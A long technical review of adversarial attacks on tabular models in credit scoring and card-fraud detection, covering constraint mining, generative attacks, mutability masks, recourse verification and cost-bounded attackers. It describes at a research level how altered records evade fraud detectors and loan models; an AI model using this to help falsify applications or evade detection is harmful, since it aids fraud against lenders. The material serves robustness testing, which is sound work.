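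In the best check on the mined rules, the researchers tried to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand so that each page's features matched the attacked record. They evaded the detector with up to six of the pages. The mined rules worked no better than simply changing fewer fields, because the miner had missed some subtle dependencies between the proportions of different types of link. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a lender should write down the formulas it knows, such as the one for the instalment, and use mining to look for rules it has overlooked.

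*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) still uses CaFA as a test, applying it to the same three datasets to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records. However, CaFA as published has no mutability mask, so on Adult it can change a person's age.

### Generating records instead of writing rules

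A generative model can learn how a record's fields relate without explicit rules. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The attack changes the compressed numbers until the target model misclassifies the rebuilt record. Because the network learned to rebuild real records, its output tends to resemble them. On six datasets, the attack produced far fewer statistical outliers than standard attacks.

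A record can be typical and still be impossible. If the network rebuilds a $10,000 loan with an instalment of $335 instead of $332.14, statistical tests are unlikely to detect the error, but the lender's software would never produce that figure.

Dyrmishi and colleagues warn in their review that up to 99% of generated samples can violate the rules of a table. The figure comes from Stoian and colleagues, who trained five generators on each of their six datasets. On WiDS, a table of clinical data, 99.9% of the records from two of the generators broke at least one rule, for example by giving a patient a maximum haemoglobin level below the minimum. On LCLD, WGAN broke the rules in every record, but the other four generators did so in 3.9% to 13.1%.

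These records were newly generated, not attacked, so the percentages don't directly measure how often a generative attack fails. The LCLD figures are probably too low, because the study used only linear inequalities. That excludes the instalment formula, and generators usually fail to match a formula exactly.

Stoian and colleagues solved the problem for linear rules by adding a layer to the end of the generator. The layer goes through the fields in a fixed order and changes each value only as much as needed to satisfy the rules, given the values already set. If the total number of accounts is set first, at 24, and the generator outputs 25 open accounts, the layer lowers the open accounts to 24. With this layer, none of the generators produced a record that broke a rule. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extends the layer to either-or rules.

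The layer makes a large difference to attacks. In *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) turned four generators into attacks and tested them on four datasets, including HELOC, which contains credit data. The best generator fooled the RLN network on 31% of HELOC records, barely more than the 28% that RLN got wrong with no attack. When the layer repaired the generator's output, the figure rose to 93%. MOEVA still did better, at 99%, but a trained generator produces records almost instantly, which would help in adversarial training. However, someone still has to write the layer's rules, which is the difficulty CaFA was designed to remove.

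### Unusual and impossible records

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish feasibility (a record obeys the rules of its domain) from plausibility (it looks realistic to an expert). Learning from data blurs the two, because a miner or a generator cannot easily distinguish a combination that cannot occur from one that has seldom occurred so far.

An autoencoder may treat the retired applicant with no income as an outlier, and a mined rule may exclude her as one of its permitted 1% of exceptions. On LCLD, a single rule could exclude about 12,000 borrowers this way. The exceptions add up because a record has to satisfy every rule. On Adult, 15.3% of real people failed at least one of the 5,000 mined rules.

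She can still apply, and the model will have to score her. Its training data probably included few applicants like her, so its score may be less reliable than usual. If a test discards every altered record that resembles hers, it may miss some of the model's worst errors.

A tester can avoid this by checking why each mined rule holds. If a rule follows from arithmetic, the definition of a field, or a check in the lender's software, a record that breaks it is impossible and the flip should not count. If the rule holds only because few borrowers have broken it so far, the flip should count, and the tester can report it separately as one that a human reviewer might question. Checking all 5,000 rules is impractical, but a tester can start with those that reject the largest number of successful attacks, since they affect the result most.

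## Limiting the attack to fields a borrower can change

A record can satisfy every rule of its table and still require changes the borrower cannot make. CaFA, for example, can produce a valid record that makes an applicant several years younger. A mutability mask prevents such changes if the tester has labelled the fields correctly and the code applies the labels. An immutability audit checks both conditions.

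### How to audit a mask

1. List the fields in their raw form, before any encoding or scaling.
2. For each field, record who writes it, how the lender verifies it, and whether the attacker could change it in the time considered.
3. Match each field to its encoded columns, and write down the formula for every field that software computes from others.
4. Run the attack without a mask and convert its output back to raw fields.
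5. For each forbidden field, count the attacked records in which it changed.
6. Run the attack again with the mask. Every count should now be zero, and the fall in successful attacks shows how far they depended on forbidden fields.

The table below applies steps 2 and 3 to some LendingClub fields, for an applicant filling in the form tonight. Lenders verify different things, so the third column is only an example.

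| Field | Who writes it | Verification | Encoded columns | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Applicant | None needed | One | Free |
| Purpose | Applicant | None | One per purpose | Free |
| Annual income | Applicant | Payslips, for some applicants | One | Free if unverified |
| Postcode | Applicant | Proof of address | One per postcode | Fixed if verified |
| Revolving balance | Credit bureau | – | One | Fixed |
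| Debt-to-income ratio | Computed from debts and income | – | One | Recomputed |
| Interest rate | Lender | – | One | Fixed, with a caveat |

Whether a field can be changed can differ between applicants. For example, LendingClub's table has a column showing whether the company verified the borrower's income. A tester could hold income constant for loans marked "verified" and let the attack change it for the rest. The mask would then be a table with one row per loan instead of a single list.

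The lender sets the interest rate after reading the application, so a borrower can change it indirectly. If a higher claimed income earns a lower rate, the lie changes both fields. To capture this, the tester has to run the lender's pricing rule on the altered application.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also treat a field as immutable if changing it would cost too much. A mask represents this poorly, because forging a payslip may not be worth the risk for a $1,000 loan but may be for a $35,000 one. If the tester can estimate the price of a change, it is better to count that price against the attack than to forbid the change.

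Steps 5 and 6 measure different things, because an attack that changes a forbidden field may succeed just as well without that change or may depend on it entirely. In FraudBench, the mask removed nearly all the feasible flips on IEEE-CIS payments but none on loans.

### Counting changes to forbidden fields

In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) attacked a logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier (another model with a straight decision boundary) and a neural network, using three datasets. Adult covers people's incomes, COMPAS covers criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, and German credit covers 1,000 loan applicants.

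The attacks were FGSM, PGD, C&W (called CW2 in the overdraft study) and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the model's decision boundary as locally straight, takes the shortest step across it and repeats until the decision changes. The table gives the number of records in which DeepFool changed each field.

| Dataset (records attacked) | Forbidden field | Logistic regression | Linear classifier | Neural network |
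|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (6,513) | Race | 17 | 0 | 648 |
| | Sex | 16 | 0 | 345 |
| | Marital status | 472 | 0 | 1,096 |
| COMPAS (1,443) | Race | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| | Sex | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| German credit (200) | Marital status and sex, in one field | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| | Foreign-worker status | 8 | 0 | 16 |

In attacks on the neural network trained on the Adult dataset, DeepFool changed race in 10% of the records and marital status in 17%. For FGSM, PGD and C&W, the count of such changes is zero in every row of the table.

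He and colleagues warn that these zeros do not show compliance, because the three attacks have no way to avoid a forbidden field. The zeros come from the one-hot encoding, which is also why FraudBench's category repair always restored the original category. Converting back to raw fields picks the largest entry in each block, so an attack that moves each column by at most *ε* can change a category only if *ε* is above 0.5.

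With a budget of 0.3, FGSM and PGD could produce a person who was 70% one race and 30% another, but the conversion would then restore the original race. The reported distances suggest this happened. On Adult, FGSM moved the logistic regression's records by an average of 0.56, about the distance from changing four numeric fields by 0.3 each. If even half of the 98 category columns had kept their changes, the distance would have been above 2.

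A tester should count changes to fields the borrower can't change twice, once in the encoded columns and once after conversion. If the model's new decision came from the unconverted record, a fractional value for race may have caused it, and the second count alone would miss that change.

The choice of forbidden fields matters as much as how violations are counted. He and colleagues name age as an example of an immutable feature, but they don't count changes to it as violations. On COMPAS, FGSM changed an average of 3.93 fields per record when attacking the logistic regression. At this budget it could change only the four numeric fields, which include age, so age stayed the same in at most 7% of records. Counting changes to age would therefore raise FGSM's violation rate from zero to at least 93%.

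The German counts need checking. They match the COMPAS counts exactly, although the German dataset is a seventh of the size, so one set may be a copying error. DeepFool did change some categories in the German data, because it altered an average of 6.0 fields per record on the neural network and only five fields are numeric.

He and colleagues forbid changes to sex, race and marital status partly on ethical grounds. For a lender, this conflates whether the model treats people differently by sex or race with whether an applicant can gain by lying. The lender can test for different treatment by deliberately changing the sex or race field to see whether the decision changes. Lying is a separate problem. If nobody verifies the marital status given on an online form, an applicant can falsify it as easily as income. Freezing that field for ethical reasons would hide the weakness from the lender.

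### Derived fields need a third label

In one COMPAS record, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old man's age to 18 but left his age category at "greater than 45". In another record, it changed both fields, which He and colleagues attributed to coincidence. A mask that froze race and sex would not have prevented the contradiction.

The debt-to-income ratio raises the same problem in credit scoring. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 a year and pays $12,000 a year on her debts, so her ratio is 20%, but she claims an income of $75,000. The table shows what the attacked record might contain, depending on how the tester labels the ratio.

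| Label for the ratio | Income | Ratio | Yearly debt payments this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | $60,000 | 20% | $12,000 |
| Free | $75,000 | 10% | $7,500 |
| Fixed | $75,000 | 20% | $15,000 |
| Recomputed | $75,000 | 16% | $12,000 |

A mask that frees both fields lets the attack lower the ratio to 10%, which removes $4,500 of debt payments that the credit bureau would still report. The test then overstates what she can achieve. Holding the ratio fixed makes the test understate it, because her lie should improve two columns, but the test lets it improve only one and adds $3,000 to her debts.

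Only the recomputed ratio matches the application that the lender would receive. A list of zeros and ones can only mark each field as fixed or changeable, so the formula for the ratio has to go into the code. The simplest way is to let the attack change only the raw fields, then calculate the ratio from them before passing them to the model. The gradient then passes through the formula, so it includes the effect of claimed income on the ratio. At an income of $60,000, each extra $1,000 lowers the ratio by about a third of a percentage point.

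Counting changes to forbidden fields would miss a ratio that the tester had wrongly marked as changeable, since the mask allows the change. The audit also needs to recompute the amounts behind each ratio. Multiplying the debt-to-income ratio by the income gives the debt payments, which should still be $12,000 after the attack. Dividing the balance by the revolving utilisation gives the credit limit. A borrower who owes $6,000 at 50% utilisation has a limit of $12,000. If the attack lowers her utilisation to 20% and leaves the balance alone, it has raised her limit to $30,000, which only her card issuer can do.

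### A masked attack on peer-to-peer loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues, at the University of Twente, applied a mask to their 396,030 LendingClub loans so that attacks could change only income, the debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, revolving utilisation, purpose and postcode. The table gives the ROC AUC of models trained without a defence. "Noise" is the salt-and-pepper attack.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
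|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |

To choose the budget, they also ran three of the attacks without a mask. At the same setting of 0.1, ROC AUC fell to 0.78 under FGSM and 0.74 under PGD. They don't name the model they used, but all three models start at about 0.90, so the mask seems to have prevented roughly two thirds or more of the drop. Without the mask, the attack could also change fields such as the interest rate, which correlates more strongly with repayment than any other numeric field does.

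FGSM and PGD give identical results on logistic regression, so the four attacks amount to three distinct ones for that model. In a linear model, the gradient has the same sign everywhere, so PGD's 40 small steps all go in one direction and end where FGSM's single step does.

ROC AUC also understates the damage DeepFool does. On the logistic regression, DeepFool leaves a higher ROC AUC than FGSM, but the model catches only 56.2% of defaulters, compared with 65.0% under FGSM and 75.8% with no attack. DeepFool stops soon after a record crosses the approval threshold. The altered defaulters therefore still rank below most reliable borrowers, which keeps the ROC AUC high, but the lender approves them.

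By the audit's second step, the mask is too generous for some fields and too strict for others. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe income, the ratio, the balance and utilisation as self-reported, although only income is. The mask also lets the attack change each of the four independently, so the attack can lower the ratio to 10% in the example above. But it freezes the loan amount and term, which the applicant chooses. The score of 0.862 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the model's performance against real applicants.

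### Scores that improve under attack

Adversarial training gave the neural network a ROC AUC of 0.952 to 0.959 on records altered by FGSM and PGD, well above the 0.903 that Niewzwaag and colleagues report for the undefended network on clean records. This is probably because the attack shifts records by a recognisable amount and seems to have altered only defaulters' records.

The number of refusals supports this. Under FGSM, the logistic regression refused 1,335 fewer applicants than with no attack. The share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. The test set has about 12,300 defaulters, so this fall accounts for almost exactly that number.

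After training on FGSM records, the neural network caught 68.4% of defaulters with unaltered records and 84.7% of those whose records FGSM had altered, so the alterations made defaulters more likely to be caught.

The shift may also have been easy to recognise. Revolving balances in the data go up to $1,743,266, so a change of 0.1 on that scale is $174,327, or 11 times the average balance. Even if removing implausible values cut the range to a tenth, a change of 0.1 would still be $17,433. Lowering balances by that much would take most of them to zero or below. The ratio and utilisation could also reveal the shift, because they were allowed to change separately and no longer move together with income and balance.

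Results on DeepFool, which makes no fixed shift, fit the same explanation. Training on FGSM raised the network's ROC AUC by 0.079 on FGSM records but by only 0.013 on DeepFool records.

A tester can check this by altering every applicant's record towards approval, whatever the later outcome. If the defended network's score then drops to its clean level or below, the earlier gain came from spotting tampered records. Altering every record is also more realistic, because an applicant may not know whether she will default. The tester can also train a small model to tell altered defaulters' records from unaltered ones. If it rarely makes a mistake, the lender's model can learn to tell them apart too.

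### Where the high clean score comes from

Models trained on LCLD reach a ROC AUC of about 0.72, while the Twente models reach 0.90 on loans from the same company. The postcode is the most likely reason for the difference, although Niewzwaag and colleagues did not test this. Model complexity does not explain it, because the logistic regression does as well as the transformer.

The paper's appendix offers some evidence by repeating the experiment on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, using the borrower's state instead of the postcode. The clean scores are only 0.70 to 0.71. The two lenders' data differ in other ways, including size, so this comparison is weak on its own.

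The noise results are more informative. Among other changes, the noise replaces some borrowers' postcodes, or their states in the Prosper data, with different ones. The table shows how much each attack lowered ROC AUC.

| Model | LendingClub, FGSM | LendingClub, noise | Prosper, FGSM | Prosper, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.008 |
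| Transformer | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.068 | 0.003 |

Random noise should do less harm than an attack that follows the gradient. It does less on Prosper but slightly more on LendingClub, so at least one of the six LendingClub fields that the noise can change must matter a great deal. It may be the postcode, the only one of the six that the Prosper data lack.

FGSM and PGD probably changed only the four numeric fields, even though the mask lists six. Niewzwaag and colleagues state that their gradient attacks never produce fractional categories, and an attack that moves a column by at most 0.1 can meet that condition only by leaving category columns unchanged.

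If so, the small drop from 0.904 to 0.862 mostly reflects a column that the attack could not change. Where people live may help to predict repayment, but it is unlikely to predict it this well, so information about the outcome may have leaked into the postcodes when someone prepared the file. In that case, no real lender could match the clean score, and the Prosper results are the better guide to what the other fields contribute. If the postcodes are genuine, an applicant who gave a false address could do far more damage than the gradient attacks did.

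Two checks would help to decide between these explanations. The tester could train the model without the postcode and see whether the score falls to about 0.7. The tester could then list the default rate for each postcode, because a large group of borrowers in one postcode who all repaid or all defaulted would be hard to explain without a leak.

### A mask in the text but not in the code

A paper can describe a mask without applying it in the attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* calls its changes "plausibility-bounded" and defines a projector that keeps immutable fields fixed, but enforces it only "conceptually". The projector is optional in the description of FGSM, and the formula for PGD only clips the record to the distance budget. A diagram caption places the projection before the attack, where it could not undo changes the attack made later.

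PGD lowered the ROC AUC in that paper from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the expected loss on the loan portfolio by about 5%. If the projector was off, changes to dates of birth or account ages may have contributed to both figures.

The higher expected loss is odd in any case. The calculation multiplies each borrower's probability of default by the size of the loan and the share the lender would lose. If it uses the model's predicted probabilities, a defaulter who fools the model should lower the expected loss. But the attack is untargeted, so it also makes reliable borrowers look risky, and they usually outnumber the defaulters.

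Auditors should therefore read the code or, better, run it. Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks in their review. For the others, a file of attacked records alongside the originals would be enough to count the changes. Niewzwaag and colleagues link to a repository, so an outsider could check whether their gradient attacks ever changed a postcode.

### Loan descriptions

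Some lenders let borrowers explain in their own words why they want the money. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Transformer Models in Credit Scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2025) study attacks on language models that score such descriptions. Niewzwaag and colleagues list the paper as one of three earlier works on attacks in peer-to-peer lending, but exclude free text from their own data. They dropped the job title because it had too many distinct values and the loan title because it largely repeated the loan purpose.

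A mask would simply mark the loan description as changeable, and rewording it takes almost no effort. A payslip check may expose an inflated income, but no document can prove a choice of words false. "I want to pay off my credit cards" and "I plan to clear my card balances" state the same fact, and the borrower is equally likely to repay whichever she writes. If only one of them gets her the loan, the model is inconsistent. Numeric fields are harder to test this way because an altered value may describe a borrower who really is a better risk.

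An attack that rewrites a borrower's description should keep the facts the same and consistent with the rest of the record. For example, a description that mentions medical bills contradicts a form that gives the purpose as debt consolidation. Limiting how much the wording changes is little help, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

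A lender could test a model by writing several versions of each description with the same facts, scoring them all and reporting how often the decision changes. It could also cap how far the description can move the score. With a cap of 0.02 in either direction and a refusal threshold of 0.5, an applicant whose other fields give a score of 0.53 would be refused however well she wrote.

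## Applicants whose decision no permitted change can alter

After settling which fields an applicant can change, and how, a tester needs to find out whether any of those changes would get her approved. For some applicants none would, and the tester can sometimes prove it.

### A scorecard with four reachable records

Suppose a lender gives two points for having no late payment on record, one for using less than 50% of the available credit and one for having a savings account. It approves anyone with three points or more. One applicant once paid a bill late, uses 70% of her credit and has no savings account. She can pay down her cards and open an account, but she can't remove the late payment, so she can reach only two points.

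| Late payment on record | Utilisation under 50% | Savings account | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 0 (her record now) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |

These four records are her reachable set, which contains every record she can get to by permitted changes, including no change at all. If *A*(*x*) is the set of changes permitted from record *x*, the reachable set is

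$$R_A(x) = \{\,x + a \;:\; a \in A(x)\,\}$$

The lender refuses all four records, so her prediction is fixed. Another applicant with the same utilisation and no savings account, but no late payment, would have scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and either change alone would alter the decision. There is no distance budget here, so any change the rules permit counts, however large.

A lender worried about manipulation will like this result, because the first applicant would still be refused if she opened a savings account only to impress the model. But she would also be refused if she cleared her debts and saved for ten years.

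### How to prove that a prediction is fixed

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call a person's ability to change a model's decision through fields she can act on "recourse". They studied linear models, which add up a weighted score as the scorecard does. If the fields can change independently, the best reachable score is the current score plus the best possible gain from each field:

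$$\max_{a \in A(x)} w \cdot (x + a) = w \cdot x + \sum_j \max_{a_j} w_j a_j$$

For the first applicant this is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which is below three, so no permitted change can alter the decision. When rules link the fields, solving an integer program (an optimisation problem in which some values must be whole numbers) can prove the same thing.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, extended the idea to any model whose fields take a limited number of values. The tester first writes down the permitted changes in a small constraint language:

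| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Immutability | The number of dependants does not change |
| Monotonicity | "Has applied before" can go from no to yes, but not back |
| Whole numbers | The number of accounts is a whole number up to 10 |
| Encoding | Exactly one of "married" and "single" is 1 |
| Implication | A person without a job works zero hours a week |
| Cause | Two more years of account history add two years to age |

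Some limits on permitted changes go beyond the domain constraints of earlier sections because they restrict how one record can change into another. A record with a PhD and a record without one are both valid, but an applicant who has a PhD cannot go back to not having one.

A solver finds the smallest permitted change. The program adds the resulting record to a list, forbids that change and runs the solver again. When the solver proves that no permitted change is left, the list is complete. Such lists can grow very long, so the program splits the fields into groups, with no rule connecting one group to another. If one group has four possible settings and another has five, the program searches for those nine settings and then combines them, instead of searching for all 20 combinations.

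Finally, the program runs the model on every record in the list. There are three possible answers:

- **Changeable:** the model approves at least one reachable record.
- **Fixed:** the list is complete and the model refuses every record on it.
- **Undetermined:** the model refuses every record found so far, but the list is incomplete.

The list depends on the rules, not the model, so a lender can build it once and use it to compare any number of models.

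Sometimes the data guarantee that an applicant can reach approval. Suppose 10% of the reliable borrowers in a dataset have records inside her reachable set. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 10% of reliable borrowers can't refuse everyone in that group, so it must approve at least one record she can reach.

### Results on lending data

Kothari and colleagues tested three models on each of three public datasets. HELOC covers home-equity credit lines, German credit is the set of 1,000 loan applicants from the previous section, and Give Me Some Credit comes from a competition to predict financial distress. The table gives the percentage of refused applicants whose prediction was fixed, with each model's ROC AUC in brackets.

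| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 5,842 | 22.2 (0.788) | 22.3 (0.788) | 31.3 (0.785) |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4 (0.760) | 7.1 (0.761) | 28.6 (0.794) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6 (0.844) | 16.5 (0.844) | 0.2 (0.793) |

On HELOC, a lender could choose XGBoost over the random forest and leave fewer people with no way to approval, without losing accuracy. The other two datasets involve a trade-off. The forest ranks German applicants best but leaves four times as many of those it refuses with no way to approval. On Give Me Some Credit, it leaves almost nobody in that position but ranks applicants much worse. A lender therefore can't rely on the type of model and has to measure each one it is considering.

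The percentages also depend on the rules. If the rules included only limits that nobody could dispute, as Kothari and colleagues intended, the true shares should be higher, because real people face further limits. But some of the published rules are stricter. The German rules freeze the loan amount and duration, which an applicant chooses. Ustun and colleagues had treated both as changeable on the same data, and in one of their examples an applicant cuts her request from $7,432 to $3,684. Freezing them makes sense only if the question is whether an applicant can get the particular loan she requested.

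In the Give Me Some Credit rules, the marker for a debt ratio of 1 or more can be turned on but not off, so an applicant above that threshold cannot get below it by paying down her debts. The HELOC rules hold an external risk estimate fixed, though it would presumably improve if she paid down her debts. If the code follows the published lists, any of these rules could make a decision look unchangeable when the applicant could in fact change it.

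### Why a failed search proves nothing

An attack that finds nothing may simply be weak, as CPGD's failure on LCLD showed. Enumerating the permitted changes makes it possible to count how often a search fails even though one of those changes would alter the decision.

Kothari and colleagues compared their results with those of DiCE, a tool that searches for changes that would alter a model's decision. For XGBoost on HELOC, DiCE found no such change for 42.7% of refused applicants. About half of them (21.1% of all those refused) could have been approved through a change it missed. DiCE proposed a change for the other 57.3%, but the proposal broke a rule for 42.1% of all refused applicants. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and a lender that included DiCE's proposals with those reasons would be advising many people to make impossible changes.

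Leaving out rules hides fixed predictions in the same way. With only basic limits on single fields, the method from Ustun and colleagues found supposed ways to gain approval for 99.9% of the applicants refused by the HELOC logistic regression. Adding rules about whether a field can increase or decrease lowered this to 85.9%. The true figure was 77.8% under the full rules, which also link fields to each other.

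### What the proof assumes

A proof that a prediction is fixed holds only for the changes that the tester permitted. If the prediction is fixed even when the tester permits too much, it remains fixed under stricter rules. But if the tester forbids a change that the applicant can make, the prediction may not be fixed for her. A claim that an applicant can get approved may be false when the tester permits too much, because the approval may depend on a change she can't make.

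For a claim about security, the permitted changes have to include lies, such as a false age on an unverified form.

The proof also covers only one model with one approval threshold, so the lender has to repeat the check after retraining. Enumeration works only when fields have a limited number of values. The Give Me Some Credit models, for example, use only whether monthly income is at least $3,000, $5,000 or $10,000. If a model uses exact income, there are far too many reachable records to list.

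For such models, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the full list with a random sample of reachable records. This works with any model, but it gives a statistical claim instead of a proof. To claim that less than a share τ of the permitted changes would win approval, with a probability α of making that claim wrongly, a tester needs at least

$$n > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log (1 - \tau)}$$

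samples. With τ at 1% and α at 5%, that is 299 samples, and the model has to refuse all of them.

Finding no approval among 299 random permitted changes is weak evidence that the decision can't be manipulated, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. If one permitted change in 10,000 wins approval, a sample of that size will miss it about 97% of the time, but a broker who hears of it can use it for every client. The result is more useful as a warning that honest applicants are unlikely to find a way to approval by chance.

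When experts disagree about the rules, Cheon and colleagues suggest running the test under each version of them. If an applicant's prediction hardly ever changes under any version, the disagreement doesn't matter for that applicant. Cheon and colleagues also remove one rule at a time to see which one keeps the decision from changing.

### Certifying whole groups of applicants

A lender can't learn what will happen to the next applicant by checking only the people in a dataset. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead check every possible record in a group at once. They call a group confined if every record in it has a fixed prediction, responsive if every record can gain approval through permitted changes, and mixed if it contains both kinds of record.

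The scorecard shows how one proof can cover a group. Let *n* be 1 for an applicant with no late payment and 0 otherwise, and let *u* and *s* be 1 if she has the points for utilisation and savings. For everyone with a late payment, whatever she changes,

$$n \le 0, \qquad u \le 1, \qquad s \le 1$$

Adding twice the first inequality to the other two gives 2*n* + *u* + *s* ≤ 2, but approval requires this sum to be at least 3. The weights 2, 1 and 1 are therefore a proof that no permitted change can lead to approval. Anyone can check it by addition, and it holds for every applicant with a late payment, whatever her current utilisation or savings.

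Farkas' lemma, a classical result in linear optimisation, guarantees that such weights exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The method, ReVer, searches for the largest group for which it can find them. The lemma allows fractional values, such as half a savings account, but Lawless and colleagues prove that this does not change the answer for most common rules. Their proof does not cover two of HELOC's rules, which ReVer handles by splitting the problem into four cases.

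In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, an applicant can change her income, her utilisation and some fields about her debts, but not her age, number of dependants, or history of late payments and delinquency. Lawless and colleagues formed 715 groups, each with one combination of the unchangeable fields, and tested a logistic regression on them.

| Dataset | Groups | Responsive | Confined | Mixed | Average time per group |
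|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 21.6% | 0.13 seconds |
| HELOC | 155 | 54.2% | 0.0% | 45.8% | 4.67 seconds |

In about 131 of the 715 combinations, an applicant cannot get approved, whatever she earns or pays off. This is a share of groups, not of people, and some groups may be very small. It may also be too high, because the rule that stops the debt ratio from falling below 1 applies here too.

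Lawless and colleagues also tried the simpler method of checking only the training records in each group. It wrongly declared 12.0% of the Give Me Some Credit groups and 37.4% of the HELOC groups responsive. Most of the trapped applicants it missed were hypothetical. Only 3.1% of the Give Me Some Credit groups and 1.9% of the HELOC groups were wrongly declared responsive and also contained a trapped applicant in the separate test data. A lender that scores far more applicants than its model was trained on will encounter more trapped applicants.

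ReVer works only for linear models. In principle it extends to tree ensembles such as XGBoost, but the optimisation problem becomes too large to solve. A lender that uses a tree ensemble can still enumerate the reachable records of individual applicants.

### Blocking manipulation or leaving a way in

A lender has good reasons to rely on fields that applicants can't change. An applicant can open a savings account the night before she applies, but she can't change the payment history that other lenders have recorded over many years. Ustun and colleagues accept that unchangeable fields can make a model both more accurate and harder to manipulate. If a lender ignored them, its losses would rise, and reliable borrowers would probably pay for them through higher interest rates. Refusal can also protect the applicant, because a person who learns how to get approved without becoming better able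 to repay may end up with a debt she can't afford.

An accurate model can also permanently exclude people who would have repaid. Kothari and colleagues construct an example with 150 applicants and two yes-or-no fields, "has applied before" and "is 60 or older", neither of which can change from yes to no. The most accurate model refuses only the 42 applicants with a yes in both fields. Of these, 27 would default and 15 would repay, but none of the 15 can do anything to get approved. The lender won't discover its mistake, because it observes repayment only for the loans it makes. A refused applicant who could change her record might eventually get a loan and prove the model wrong by repaying it.

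Applicants cannot manipulate a model that uses only unchangeable fields, but every refusal is permanent. Cheon and colleagues call dropping all changeable fields an extreme measure, since it also throws away useful information. A linear model that uses only changeable fields gives every applicant a way to get approved, as long as it approves some people, but dishonest applicants can use it too.

In a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a field that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording whether the person has defaulted recently instead. This is a partial remedy, since an applicant can change the new field by repaying on time, but not immediately.

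The lender can check such a design by running the verification twice, with a different set of permitted changes each time. Suppose the scorecard counts only late payments from the past two years, and the first applicant's late payment was last month.

| | Tonight, lies included | Two years of honest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | Stays on record | No longer counts |
| Utilisation | Stays at 70%, as the bureau reports it | Can fall below 50% |
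| Savings account | Can open one | Can open one |
| Best reachable score | 1 | 4 |
| Decision | Fixed refusal | Changeable |

A lender should want this result for her. But the applicant with no late payment already has two points and can gain the third tonight by opening a savings account. The lender could prevent this by giving the point only for accounts that have been open for six months, so that honest savers can still earn it but nobody can get it by opening an account just before applying.

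## Pricing each change in dollars: card fraud and home credit

Opening a savings account tonight and saving for two years can earn an applicant the same points on a scorecard, but saving for two years costs far more. Neither a list of permitted changes nor a distance budget accounts for this difference. Kireev and colleagues propose limiting an attack by its cost to the attacker, measured in money where possible.

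Other studies use "cost" more loosely. CaFA's full title describes its attacks as "cost-aware", but Ben-Tov and colleagues measure cost by the largest scaled change and the number of fields changed, so a bank can't tell from either measure whether an attack would make money.

### Cost, gain and profit

A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed amount *ε* to spend. She accepts any valid record *x′* that changes the decision and that she can afford:

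$$F(x') \neq y, \qquad c(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

A utility-bounded attacker also considers what a success would bring in. Her utility is the gain *g* minus the cost *c*, and she goes ahead only if it reaches a margin *τ* that she has set in advance:

$$F(x') \neq y, \qquad g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau$$

Suppose a thief has to spend $100 to get a payment past the detector and won't bother for a profit below $150.

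| Payment | Cost of evasion | Utility | Most she would spend | Does she attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | $100 | $50 | No |
| $2,000 | $100 | $1,900 | $1,850 | Yes |

The fourth column is the gain minus the margin. If the changes don't affect the gain, a utility-bounded attack is a cost-bounded attack that uses this amount as each record's budget. A fixed budget of $100 would count both payments as equally serious failures of the detector, and a fixed budget of $50 would count neither as a failure.

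The gain can also account for the risk of detection. If the bank reverses 40% of such payments before the thief can use the money, the $200 payment brings in $120 on average, and her utility falls from $100 to $20.

Most of the experiments hold the gain fixed, so the thief can't change the payment amount, even though the paper's own example of a worrying change is a rise from $200 to $2,000. One extra test allows larger payments at a cost of $1 per additional dollar. A larger payment then adds as much to the cost as to the gain, so it can't raise the profit by itself, and the results against undefended models hardly changed. A price near zero would have made a harder test, because a thief with a stolen card is spending someone else's money.

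### Searching a graph of prices

Each field has a price, and an attack costs the total for the fields it changes. For the IEEE-CIS payments, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20, so changing all three costs $20.30.

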